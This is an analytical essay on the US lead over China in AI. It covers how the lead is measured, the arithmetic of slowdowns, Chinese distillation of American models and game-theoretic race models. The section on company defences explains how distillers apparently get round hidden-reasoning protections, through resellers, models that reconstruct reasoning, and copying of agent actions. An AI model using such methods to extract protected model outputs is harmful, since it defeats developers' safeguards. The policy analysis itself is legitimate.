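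By late November 2026 there were early signs of how tighter policy might affect the lead. The Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American developers had strengthened defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware reported that China's lag, then three to six months, might grow to as much as nine, and that Zhipu AI had allegedly delayed releases for lack of chips. The nine-month figure is a loose projection for open models. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, close to the long-run average.

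Public predictions tend to be about rank. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, tracks a prediction about whether a Chinese model will take first place on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. When the entry was last updated, Chinese models had reached the top five, but none had taken and held first place. Such a prediction is easy to settle but of little use for judging a slowdown, since a Chinese model could hold first place for a week because an American company had delayed a release. A forecast of the lead in months on a set date would be more useful, with the index and the dating rule fixed in advance.

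### Planning a slowdown around an uncertain lead

Amodei's rule that the delay must not exceed the lead is only as reliable as the estimate of the lead. Suppose American companies believe they are nine months ahead and decide to use the whole lead, while Chinese developers continue at their usual speed. If the true lead is four months and the Americans halt completely, Chinese developers overtake them after four months, and the Americans are five months behind when they restart. If the Americans instead work at half speed, they would plan to slow down for 18 months, but Chinese developers would overtake them after eight.

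Epoch AI's count would give no warning that the lead was shrinking, whether American companies stopped or slowed to half speed. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies stop on 1 January. By 1 March, Chinese models have reached the level that American ones reached the previous August, so the count is still seven months. It stays there until 1 August, when Chinese models match the best American ones and the count drops straight to zero. If American companies slow to half speed instead, the count stays at seven months until August and then begins to fall.

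In the mistaken plan, the measured lead is therefore still nine months when China overtakes the US, even at half speed. The mistake could have come from a strong Chinese model that its developer kept private, or from tests that underrate Chinese models. The Americans would find out when the private model was released or when users noticed that Chinese models worked better than American ones.

The gap in points on the index is a better gauge because it starts to shrink as soon as the leader slows down. After a complete halt, it would close by a little over one point a month. The margin of error is typically about two points either way, so the change would be detectable after roughly two months, or four if the leader continued at half speed. That would confirm only that the slowdown is having its expected effect. If the starting estimate of the lead was five months too long, the gap in points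 would shrink at the expected rate and still look comfortable when China took the lead.

The leader can guard against being overtaken only by planning for a shorter lead than its best guess. If leads of four, seven and nine months were equally likely, a four-month delay would never let China overtake. A seven-month delay would let China overtake in one case out of three, and a nine-month delay in two out of three. But if the lead is actually nine months, a leader that delays by only four gives up five months it could have spent on alignment.

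## Whether Chinese AI would slow if American AI did

Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead assumes that Chinese developers keep going at full speed. If the Americans slow down more than that, he writes, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead", a line that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. In December 2026 ChinaTalk tested the assumption and concluded that the US could slow down and keep its lead more easily than most people think, because Chinese developers get so much of their progress from American ones.

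The article calls this help "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind another rider, where there is less wind, to keep pace with much less effort. It calculates how far behind China would be on its own by adding X, the number of months China gains by drafting, to the observed US lead, which averages about seven months by Epoch AI's count. If X is zero, Amodei's assumption is right.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

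IFP estimates the largest part of X from compute. It starts with the lead of about 13 months that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce. That ratio already counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP then uses the limited evidence on distillation, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, to estimate that copying shortens the lead by about 6.5 months.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same result in terms of compute, saying that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the compute would. This agrees because a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings and fourfold is two, so distillation cancels half the advantage and half the 13 months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington think tank, similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan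 Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article cites researchers who put the gap at three to six months.

The estimate has several weak points, starting with the R1 experiments. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's worked answers, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult school mathematics contest. A copy of roughly R1's size scored 72.6%, and the smallest copy 28.9%. Distillation cut the training compute needed by a factor of several on one set of science questions and by a factor of hundreds on one set of mathematics problems. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI paper, calls the evidence patchy and guesses that the gain across many skills is "several-fold". A threefold gain would be worth about five months at IFP's rate, and an eightfold gain almost ten.

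DeepSeek was also copying its own model, so it could see every step of R1's reasoning. A company copying a rival's model usually sees much less of the reasoning, so it may gain less.

The result depends just as much on the compute ratio. At IFP's rate, Parrack's ratio of about 3.5 to one between individual companies should produce a lead of six months. That is about what testers observe, so compute alone would explain the lead, with no effect from distillation. With Ho's rough figure of ten to one, the expected lead is 11 months, and drafting shortens it by about four.

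The figures fit together less well when unreleased models are included. ChinaTalk allows two months for them, which makes the US lead nine months. Adding 6.5 months for distillation gives more than 15 months, but compute alone is supposed to produce a lead of only 13. The mismatch is larger if drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, as ChinaTalk thinks, because distillation is only one part of it.

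### What Chinese developers get from American ones

Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, in breach of its terms. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months.

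Copying a model's abilities takes less compute than developing them. American developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a great deal of compute, but the finished model's answers show much of what it learned, so another model can learn from them. One small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, the Hindustan Times reports.

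When a company distils a rival's model, it trains its own model on the rival's answers. How much it gains depends partly on how many answers it collects and how much compute it has, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that American data centres generate the answers, so the copier doesn't have to use its own chips for that. CNAS adds that once one Chinese company has the gains, others can distil from its model. Blocking most copiers may therefore achieve less than it seems to.

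The copying is heaviest in programming. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report came from MiniMax, which focused on getting models to write software on their own. According to ChinaTalk, programming is also the skill in which Chinese models are closest to American ones. It may be the most dangerous skill too, since AI research and hacking both consist largely of writing code.

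*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) makes the best case that copying from American models matters less than Americans believe. Its writer works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models. The paper argues that copied answers mostly give a model a start. The large gains then come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, where another model's answers are of little use. At that stage developers are limited by the quality of their practice tasks and automatic marking, which they have to build themselves. DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that it could train a reasoning model without any copied reasoning, though less efficiently. If American companies cut off access, Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write worked solutions, as American companies pay American experts.

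Epoch AI agrees that distillation cannot replace large-scale reinforcement learning. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that distillation improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese companies have made real innovations. Distillation could still put Chinese companies several months ahead of where they would otherwise be, because a better starting point saves compute, which they are short of. Anthropic attributes China's closeness to the US in AI to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, but does not say how much each contributes. It also has a commercial interest in the question, because it sells the models that Chinese companies copy.

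Followers also learn which methods work. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies had their own, some trained with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. The estimate is 60 times a year or 16, depending on how the data are averaged, and the author expects about 20 over the next year. At 20 times a year, a developer seven months behind needs about a sixth of the compute that the leader used. The estimate probably includes some gains from distillation, so it shouldn't be added to IFP's estimate.

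Ho doubts that borrowed methods help followers much more than leaders. American companies read Chinese papers too, and a company that learned a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they have a lot to work out for themselves.

Waiting also makes training data cheaper. American developers pay high prices for the newest specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise. Sellers often offer them more widely, and for much less, some months later. ChinaTalk gives the hypothetical example of two identical companies, one of which waits, pays a tenth of the price for the same training, and can spend the savings on something else. Distillation meets much the same need. Interconnected's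 *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* finds that labs do it mainly to make up quickly for a lack of data.

The remaining channels include researchers changing jobs, reading one another's blog posts and talking at parties in San Francisco, and spies stealing secrets or model weights. Nobody seems to have estimated how many months China gains from any of them. Unlike the other channels, stealing a model would bring China level with the American frontier at once, and a spy could take one that its developer had never released.

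### The companies' defences

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. Both now hide their models' full reasoning, run software that flags attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning customers send back. Anthropic has also begun charging for suspicious requests that its models refuse. It says early evidence suggests the measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and that they might cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now do so in under 1%. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that DeepSeek is struggling with the hidden reasoning.

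These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic's measures the amount of data, not the benefit from it. Epoch AI notes that a developer can distil R1 with about four billion tokens (fragments of words), and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If so, a 90% cut would have left MiniMax with ten billion, more than enough to copy a model like R1, and a 99% cut would have left one billion. Newer and more capable models probably take more data to copy.

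Anthropic itself expects attackers to get around the defences. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions. In programming, the model edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, so its actions can't be hidden from the customer. A Chinese company can copy those actions and check the code by running it.

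The US government may not help much. According to Lawfare, Washington probably lacks the leverage to stop the trade in conversation logs. In June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but the administration held back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

### The arithmetic when the follower slows too

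Suppose American companies work at a fraction s of their normal speed, and Chinese developers, who now have less to copy, work at a fraction r of theirs. In one month the Americans make s months of normal progress and the Chinese make r months, so the lead shrinks by r − s. If the lead is L and the Americans want to keep a margin m, they can continue for (L − m) / (r − s) months. Each of those months sets them back 1 − s months from where they would have been. Multiplying the two gives the total delay they can afford:

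D = (L − m)(1 − s) / (r − s)

When Chinese developers keep their full speed, r is 1 and the formula reduces to L − m, which is Amodei's rule. Suppose instead that the US has a seven-month lead with no margin, and that the Americans slow to half speed and the Chinese to three-quarter speed. The lead then shrinks by a quarter of a month each month, so it lasts 28 months, and the Americans gain 14 months of delay rather than seven. If the Chinese slow at least as much as the Americans (r ≤ s), the lead never runs out.

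| Chinese speed (r) | Affordable delay if the US halts | Affordable delay at half speed | Duration at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| 0.9 | 8 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 35 months | 70 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | No limit | No limit |

If US developers slowed to half speed, the answer would change greatly between r = 0.75 and r = 0.6, and nobody has measured r nearly that precisely. The columns are also hard to compare because r depends on s. It should be lower under a halt, which would leave Chinese developers with less to copy than a slowdown to half speed would.

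Estimating how much of China's progress is independent of American progress avoids both problems. Suppose half of it is independent and the other half rises and falls with American progress. Each month of American delay would then delay China by half a month, so the lead would shrink by only half a month. The US could therefore delay by twice its lead before using it up, however sharply it slowed. In general, the longest possible delay is the usable lead divided by the independent share of China's progress. If that share is 80%, a seven-month lead allows a delay of just under nine months.

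IFP's finding that distillation closes half the gap does not mean that distillation accounts for half of China's speed. By IFP's figures, China would be 13 months behind without distillation, but it would still advance as its chip supply grew. If the US stopped altogether, China would draw level after about 13 months without any distillation. In fact it starts only seven months behind and could keep copying the American models already on sale, so it would draw level after between seven and 13 months. If the US instead continued at half speed, China would take 14 to 26 months to draw level, and American AI would be delayed by seven to 13 months. The delay is limited in either case because China would keep advancing. The US could slow indefinitely without being caught only if Chinese developers could not advance at all without new American models, which DeepSeek's record makes hard to believe.

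In the first months of an American slowdown, Chinese developers would lose little speed because they would still be learning from models released before it began. They should slow down as they approach the American frontier and find less to copy. A three-month American pause might therefore shrink the US lead by almost three months, while a longer pause would shrink it by less than the pause's full length.

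Cutting off distillation and relying on it to slow China both appeal to people who want a slowdown, but they cannot add the two gains together. If American companies leave distillation alone and half of China's progress depends on them, their seven-month lead allows a delay of 14 months. If they stop it completely and China falls back to 13 months behind, they can delay for only 13 months, because China would no longer slow down when they do. The Hindustan Times article compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may sometimes go faster than the boat but does not overtake it. The comparison similarly suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting off distillation.

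### Limits on inputs

ChinaTalk applies its reasoning to two kinds of slowdown. One restricts what companies can use, such as compute or automated AI research. ChinaTalk expects the US to lose a chunk of its lead under such restrictions, but probably not all of it.

Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a company can give up a lot of compute and lose fairly little time. At IFP's rate, halving the research compute of American companies would delay them by just over three months. Larsen and Dean's illustrative cut, from 64% of compute to 19%, would delay them by almost six. After that larger cut, a seven-month lead would shrink to about one month if Chinese developers kept their full speed, or to about four if they lost half a month for every month the Americans lost.

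Larsen and Dean expect a larger loss. They think a 15% cap would delay recursive self-improvement by a year, which is longer than the whole lead. The US would then stay ahead only if half of China's progress depended on American progress, and only by a month. ChinaTalk's conclusion that the lead would survive is therefore reasonable for a moderate cap, but it holds for a strict one only if Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

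Ordinary safety rules would shorten the US lead far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands, other than a full pause, would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. If that means losing 2% of American compute, the lead would shrink by about three days at IFP's rate.

Restricting automated research could hurt the American lead more than the compute figures suggest. Ho, like Anthropic, thinks that AI systems that speed up their developers' research could widen the lead even if the compute ratio stayed the same. Chinese developers could not easily copy this gain through distillation, because they would be copying the finished model's answers, not the research system that produced the model. A ban on automated research would give up the gain, and a ban only in the US would leave China free to build its own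 automated research systems.

### Delays before release

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies wait longer before each release. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to last, and perhaps widen, because Chinese developers would have older models to learn from. If drafting is worth about six months and American companies hold their models six months longer, Chinese developers lose access to roughly six months of newer models.

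If American companies hold models longer before release, the effect on the measured lead depends on how much Chinese developers copy. Suppose American companies now hold each model for two months and Chinese developers match it seven months after release, so the measured lead is seven months and the true lead is nine. The Americans then extend the hold to eight months. If Chinese developers make progress only by copying, they still match each model seven months after release, and the true lead grows to 15 months. If they copy nothing, the longer hold doesn't slow them. The true lead stays at nine months, but the measured lead falls to one, because American models reach the public six months later.

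Officials who already feel that no lead is enough would see the measured US lead. But delaying American releases would be a good test of whether Chinese developers depend on American models. If Chinese releases came later too, that would suggest they do.

American companies would lose revenue during the delay, though ChinaTalk thinks customers would not necessarily take their money to Chinese companies.

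The main objection to release delays is that they do not slow work inside the companies. If the companies used unreleased models for their own research, the true lead could widen through the kind of progress that people who want a slowdown fear most. ChinaTalk suggests pairing release delays with limits on inputs. The limits would slow work inside the companies, and the delays would preserve some of the lead lost to the limits.

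### Pooled chips and self-reliance

China could also respond to an American slowdown by concentrating its chips in fewer projects. At IFP's rate, doubling the compute of the strongest Chinese project would gain it about three months, and pooling the chips of four equal companies would gain 6.5, as much as IFP thinks distillation adds. Beijing could do this only once, but it would offset much of what Chinese developers lost by having less to copy. Pooling would be difficult because Chinese companies are rivals with their own models and customers, and the project would have to make less advanced hardware work at a huge scale. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 leading Nvidia chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's best, with more energy and harder engineering.

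Shortages might concentrate China's chips in its largest companies without any order from Beijing. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an IFP estimate that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If the controls stopped both, China would have a little over half its present compute, which at IFP's rate would set it back almost three months. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large stockpiles and first claim on the best Chinese chips, while smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have neither. Even so, Tencent's president has said its model training will slow.

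A lab that stops copying its rivals may also become able to overtake them. In July Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, told its AI staff not to distil from other companies' models. According to a Chinese newsletter's paraphrase, he said distillation would at best keep closing the gap with the Americans and that it would be "difficult to truly surpass" them that way. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with the Soviet chip industry, which stayed in second place because its engineers had orders to copy an American microchip exactly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original. Some Chinese researchers also think recursive self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation will not have built.

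If an American slowdown pushed more companies to follow ByteDance, China might slow at first and then advance with less help than before. The formula uses one fixed speed for China, so it would not reflect that change. ChinaTalk and Ho both doubt that companies with little compute would find new methods faster than those with a lot, since testing ideas takes chips. They also note that the US has produced most of the major innovations so far. A self-reliant China is therefore unlikely to surge while the compute gap lasts, but a slowdown of two or three years would give Chinese developers time to learn and Chinese chipmakers time to improve.

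ByteDance is the closest thing to a test of what a Chinese company can do without American models. Zhang admits that the company is falling behind because of his decision not to distill them, which suggests that distillation helped. The Information reported another motive for the decision, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. ByteDance has more chips and income than most of its Chinese rivals, so if it still trails them after a year or two, Chinese companies probably depend heavily on American models.

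## What formal models of races say about the size of a lead

Game theorists work out how careful each racer would choose to be, given what it wants and what it expects its rival to do, whereas the arithmetic of a delay treats each side's behaviour as fixed. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no racer would gain by changing its own choice alone. A wide lead makes a race safer in some models, but in others it makes a race more dangerous or has no effect. The results differ because of a few assumptions, which the two sides of the policy debate also disagree about.

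### The basic race

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

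A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − g. If it goes just below that level, its AI works with a probability of about s − g, so its expected payoff is s − g. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Undercutting the leader pays when

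s − g > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > g / e

The leader therefore chooses s = g / e, or full safety if the gap is larger than the enmity. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is only 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. At this lower enmity, the follower would get 0.3 whether it undercut the leader or let the leader win, so it has no reason to undercut. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule, and a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager reproduces it as a special case.

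In this model a wider lead helps until it equals the enmity, and after that it adds nothing. That gives a possible answer to Qian's question about how large a lead would be enough. The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so a gap of 1 is the capability a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose that doing so would save a developer 12 months, and that enmity is at its maximum. A seven-month lead would then be a gap of about 0.58, and the leader would choose a safety level of 0.58. A 12-month lead would be enough for full safety, and a 24-month lead would be no better. But if dropping precautions saved 24 months, the leader would need a 24-month lead for full safety. Nobody knows how many months full precautions would add, or whether any amount of care would make the first very powerful AI completely safe.

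The result also depends on the assumption that the leader has no reason to hurry except its rival. In the model, the leader gains nothing by finishing a month earlier, so it uses its whole lead for safety. Critics of the wide-lead strategy doubt this assumption. A company that loses customers and investors every month it waits would use only part of its lead for safety.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because the second-best team is then likely to be closer to the best. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum μ, the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ / (n + 1). With μ and enmity both at 1, the paper's formula gives a disaster risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

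### How much luck there is in the race

In the basic race the team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win by luck. If one state is ahead by d after both have paid for their precautions, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. With an advantage of 0.3, the stronger state wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the basic race.

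A state that takes fewer precautions is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. With maximum enmity, the two effects balance when a state's safety level equals 1 / (m × its rival's chance of winning), up to a limit of 1, where m is the decisiveness of the race. Two equal rivals in a race with a decisiveness of 5 would each choose a safety level of 1 / (5 × 0.5), or 0.4. The table gives the solutions for wider gaps, still with maximum enmity.

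| Gap | Disaster risk in a fully decisive race | Leader's safety at m = 5 | Follower's safety at m = 5 | Follower's chance of winning at m = 5 | Disaster risk at m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0.53 | 0.32 | 38% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 29% | 42% |

A wider lead still lowers the risk when luck matters, but by much less. Going from a tie to a gap of 0.6 cuts the risk by 18 percentage points, compared with 60 in the decisive race. The follower takes fewer precautions the further behind it is. The race gets safer overall only because the follower is less likely to win and the leader can take more precautions.

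Emery-Xu and colleagues find that decisive races are usually more dangerous, and they expect races to become more decisive towards the end. The race to build the atomic bomb became more decisive in this way. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The US spent heavily on building one, and in 1945 it went ahead with the first test although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The AI race would also become more decisive if recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow quickly. The size of the lead would then matter most in the last months before very powerful AI, when a narrow lead would be most dangerous.

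### Whether the racers know the gap

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

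A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team usually loses to a stronger and more careful one. When each team also knows the other's capability, the winner takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, however strong they both are.

This result depends on decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is low, so that luck plays a large part, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, because states that learn they are far apart compete less and states that learn they are close have little to gain by cutting corners. In one of their simulations, with fairly high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer once decisiveness rises above about 6.

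They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The US responded with a crash programme, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. This shows that a country may race hard because it wrongly thinks it is behind. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the US mainly built more missiles and the paper does not show that it built them less carefully. Albert Einstein's view of the atomic bomb is a clearer case of misjudging a rival. He said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

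The AI race is somewhere between the two cases. Some models are public, but the strongest models inside companies are not, and estimates of the US lead differ by months. Better measurement of the lead would probably make the race safer if it showed a wide gap, but it could make both sides more reckless if it showed a near tie shortly before an intelligence explosion.

### A follower that gambles

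In the basic race model, somebody always builds the AI, and each competitor chooses only how carefully to build it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), also lets each state wait. Two states advance through three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up a level in each period. At any time, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or hold off. Deploying the most powerful version carries the highest risk of a disaster that harms both states. At the third level, a state can deploy safely and is certain to win unless its rival gets there too.

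Waiting makes near-equals more cautious, because each has a fair chance of being first to the safe version. Suppose both wait and each expects to lose half the time. Losing costs e and a disaster costs 1, so waiting has an expected cost of e / 2. If one of them deploys a weaker version that wins with probability w and causes a disaster with probability d, it saves e / 2 when it wins and loses an extra 1 − e / 2 when there is a disaster. It prefers to wait if

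e × (w + d) ≤ 2d

For example, if d is 1%, w is 5% and enmity is 0.3, the left side is 1.8% and the right side is 2%, so both wait. If enmity rises to 0.5, the left side is 3% and both deploy. This matches the paper's condition for a race with no risk.

The follower gains less by waiting, since it will probably lose. Suppose it thinks it has a 90% chance of losing if it waits, and its enmity is 0.8, so the expected harm of waiting is 0.72. It could instead deploy a crude system now, with a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of doing nothing. The expected harm of deploying is 0.10 plus 60% of 0.72, or about 0.53, so it gambles. If the system had only a 3% chance of winning, the expected harm of deploying would be about 0.73, and the follower would wait. It would also wait if its enmity were only 0.1. These figures are invented, but they reproduce Stafford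 and colleagues' finding that a follower gambles when it badly wants to avoid losing and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working.

When enmity is high and the follower's technology is strong enough to win, a tie is safer than a gap, because a follower that has caught up understands the technology better and can deploy something equally powerful with much less risk. When enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology is too weak to win, the follower holds off and a gap is safer than a tie. With high enmity, the most dangerous gap is therefore an intermediate one, in which the follower is too far behind to expect to win by waiting but close enough to win by rushing.

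That result is awkward for both sides of the argument over the US lead. It supports near-equality only if enmity between Washington and Beijing is high, which also makes a treaty harder. Advocates of a wide lead have to show that 12 or 24 months would put China too far behind to gamble, and that the lead would not stay at the dangerous size for long as it grew. The model has only three levels of knowledge, so nobody can convert its gaps into months. Stafford and colleagues advise against trying to widen or narrow gaps on the basis of the model, and think that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity either has no effect or makes the race riskier.

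They also find that safety research can backfire. In one simulation with fairly low enmity, each deployment at the limit of a state's knowledge carries a set risk of disaster. When that risk is above about 20%, neither state deploys at its limit while one is ahead of the other. Between 17% and 20%, the follower still holds back. Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage, and the total risk over the whole race jumps. A leader that used its lead to make dangerous systems slightly safer could therefore encourage both states to deploy them. Larger safety gains still lower the total risk, and a wider lead may give developers time to make them.

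### A follower that gives up

Economists reached a more optimistic result about followers in the 1980s, when they studied patent races. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms that pay for research every month, where the firm with more experience is more likely to make the discovery. The patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but both would lose money if both stayed in the race to the end.

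An extremely small head start can decide a race. Suppose competing against an active rival is profitable only for a firm with at least 12 months of experience. A firm that started one month earlier reaches 12 months while its rival has 11. The leader will then certainly stay, and the rival will quit because staying would lose it money. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the rival never enters.

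The argument fails if the follower can overtake. If the research has two stages, a firm that is behind in the first stage might still finish it first, so it keeps competing. The same can happen if each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay. In these cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower drops out only when the leader is far enough ahead. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, similarly find that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Otherwise, competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage of the race.

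Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, model a two-stage race in which firms can vary their effort. The leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder still if the follower catches up. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, found some support for this in similar laboratory races, where average effort was highest when the players were tied.

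The patent models contain no disaster, so effort in them is simply spending. Their results would favour a wide lead if effort in an AI race meant less care. In these models, a follower gives up because research costs money and second place is worth nothing. Chinese AI companies, however, can earn money from second place, since they sell and give away useful models without leading the frontier. A government that fears for its security may also keep paying for a race that a company would abandon. The follower's chances of overtaking are better in AI than in the simplest patent race, because it can copy much of the leader's progress and companies hide their best models.

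If the trailing competitor gave up, that would help safety only if the leader then slowed down. A leader that acts as if it had no rival sets its own pace, which could be careful if its managers fear a disaster or fast if they want the revenue sooner.

### Whether a disaster hits everyone

Most formal models of AI races assume that a disaster harms both sides equally. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this may have no effect on a race, though people often expect it to restrain one because nobody wants to cause a catastrophe that would kill them too. Suppose that deploying first is worth 10, deploying second is worth 2, and there is a 10% chance, whoever goes first, of a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. Going first is then worth 10 − 100 and going second is worth 2 − 100. The difference is 8, and it would still be 8 if the loss were a million.

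The disaster does not affect the choice in this case, but only because it is equally likely whoever wins. In the basic race, a follower that wins by taking fewer precautions than the leader is more likely to cause a disaster. Without that difference, a leader with a gap of 0.3 would take no precautions. A state's decision about AI therefore depends on whether it believes that waiting would lower the total risk. If it thinks its rival will build the same AI just as carelessly a few months later, even an enormous danger will not make it wait, however long its lead.

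*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has an even bleaker model, in which states care more about relative capability than about absolute safety. A state that pauses while its opponent keeps racing becomes less secure, so both cut their alignment work to the minimum. No lead is large enough to make the leader feel safe stopping, which is a formal version of Qian's worry that the sufficient lead keeps growing. This result follows almost directly from the assumption about what states want. If extra capability mattered less to a country already far ahead, a large enough lead could make a pause worthwhile.

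*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies both the risk and the gap between the two states. It calculates how bad a loss of control over superintelligence would have to be for each state to pause even if its rival kept going. These thresholds differ for the leader and the follower, and they change with the gap. Under some combinations of risk and gap, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Under others, the danger makes racing a "suicide mission" for the follower. The hopeful finding is that self-interest alone could lead both countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The paper uses 15% as its estimate of the risk of catastrophe and describes the studies behind that figure as very uncertain.

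### Races in which the leader can pause

Recent models follow a race through time, which makes them easier to compare with actual proposals for pacing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. In what the paper calls a pacing profile, the follower always races, while the leader races until its AI is a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or the follower catches up.

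Suppose the leader pauses when its AI is six months of full-speed progress ahead of safety research, which advances at half that speed and so needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower is seven months behind, the pause ends after seven months, when the follower catches up. If it is 24 months behind, the pause lasts the full 12 months. A longer lead therefore means a longer pause, but only up to the time safety research needs to catch up. The paper also finds that racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can. Two firms that each expect the other to race may race even though they would give up little by pausing.

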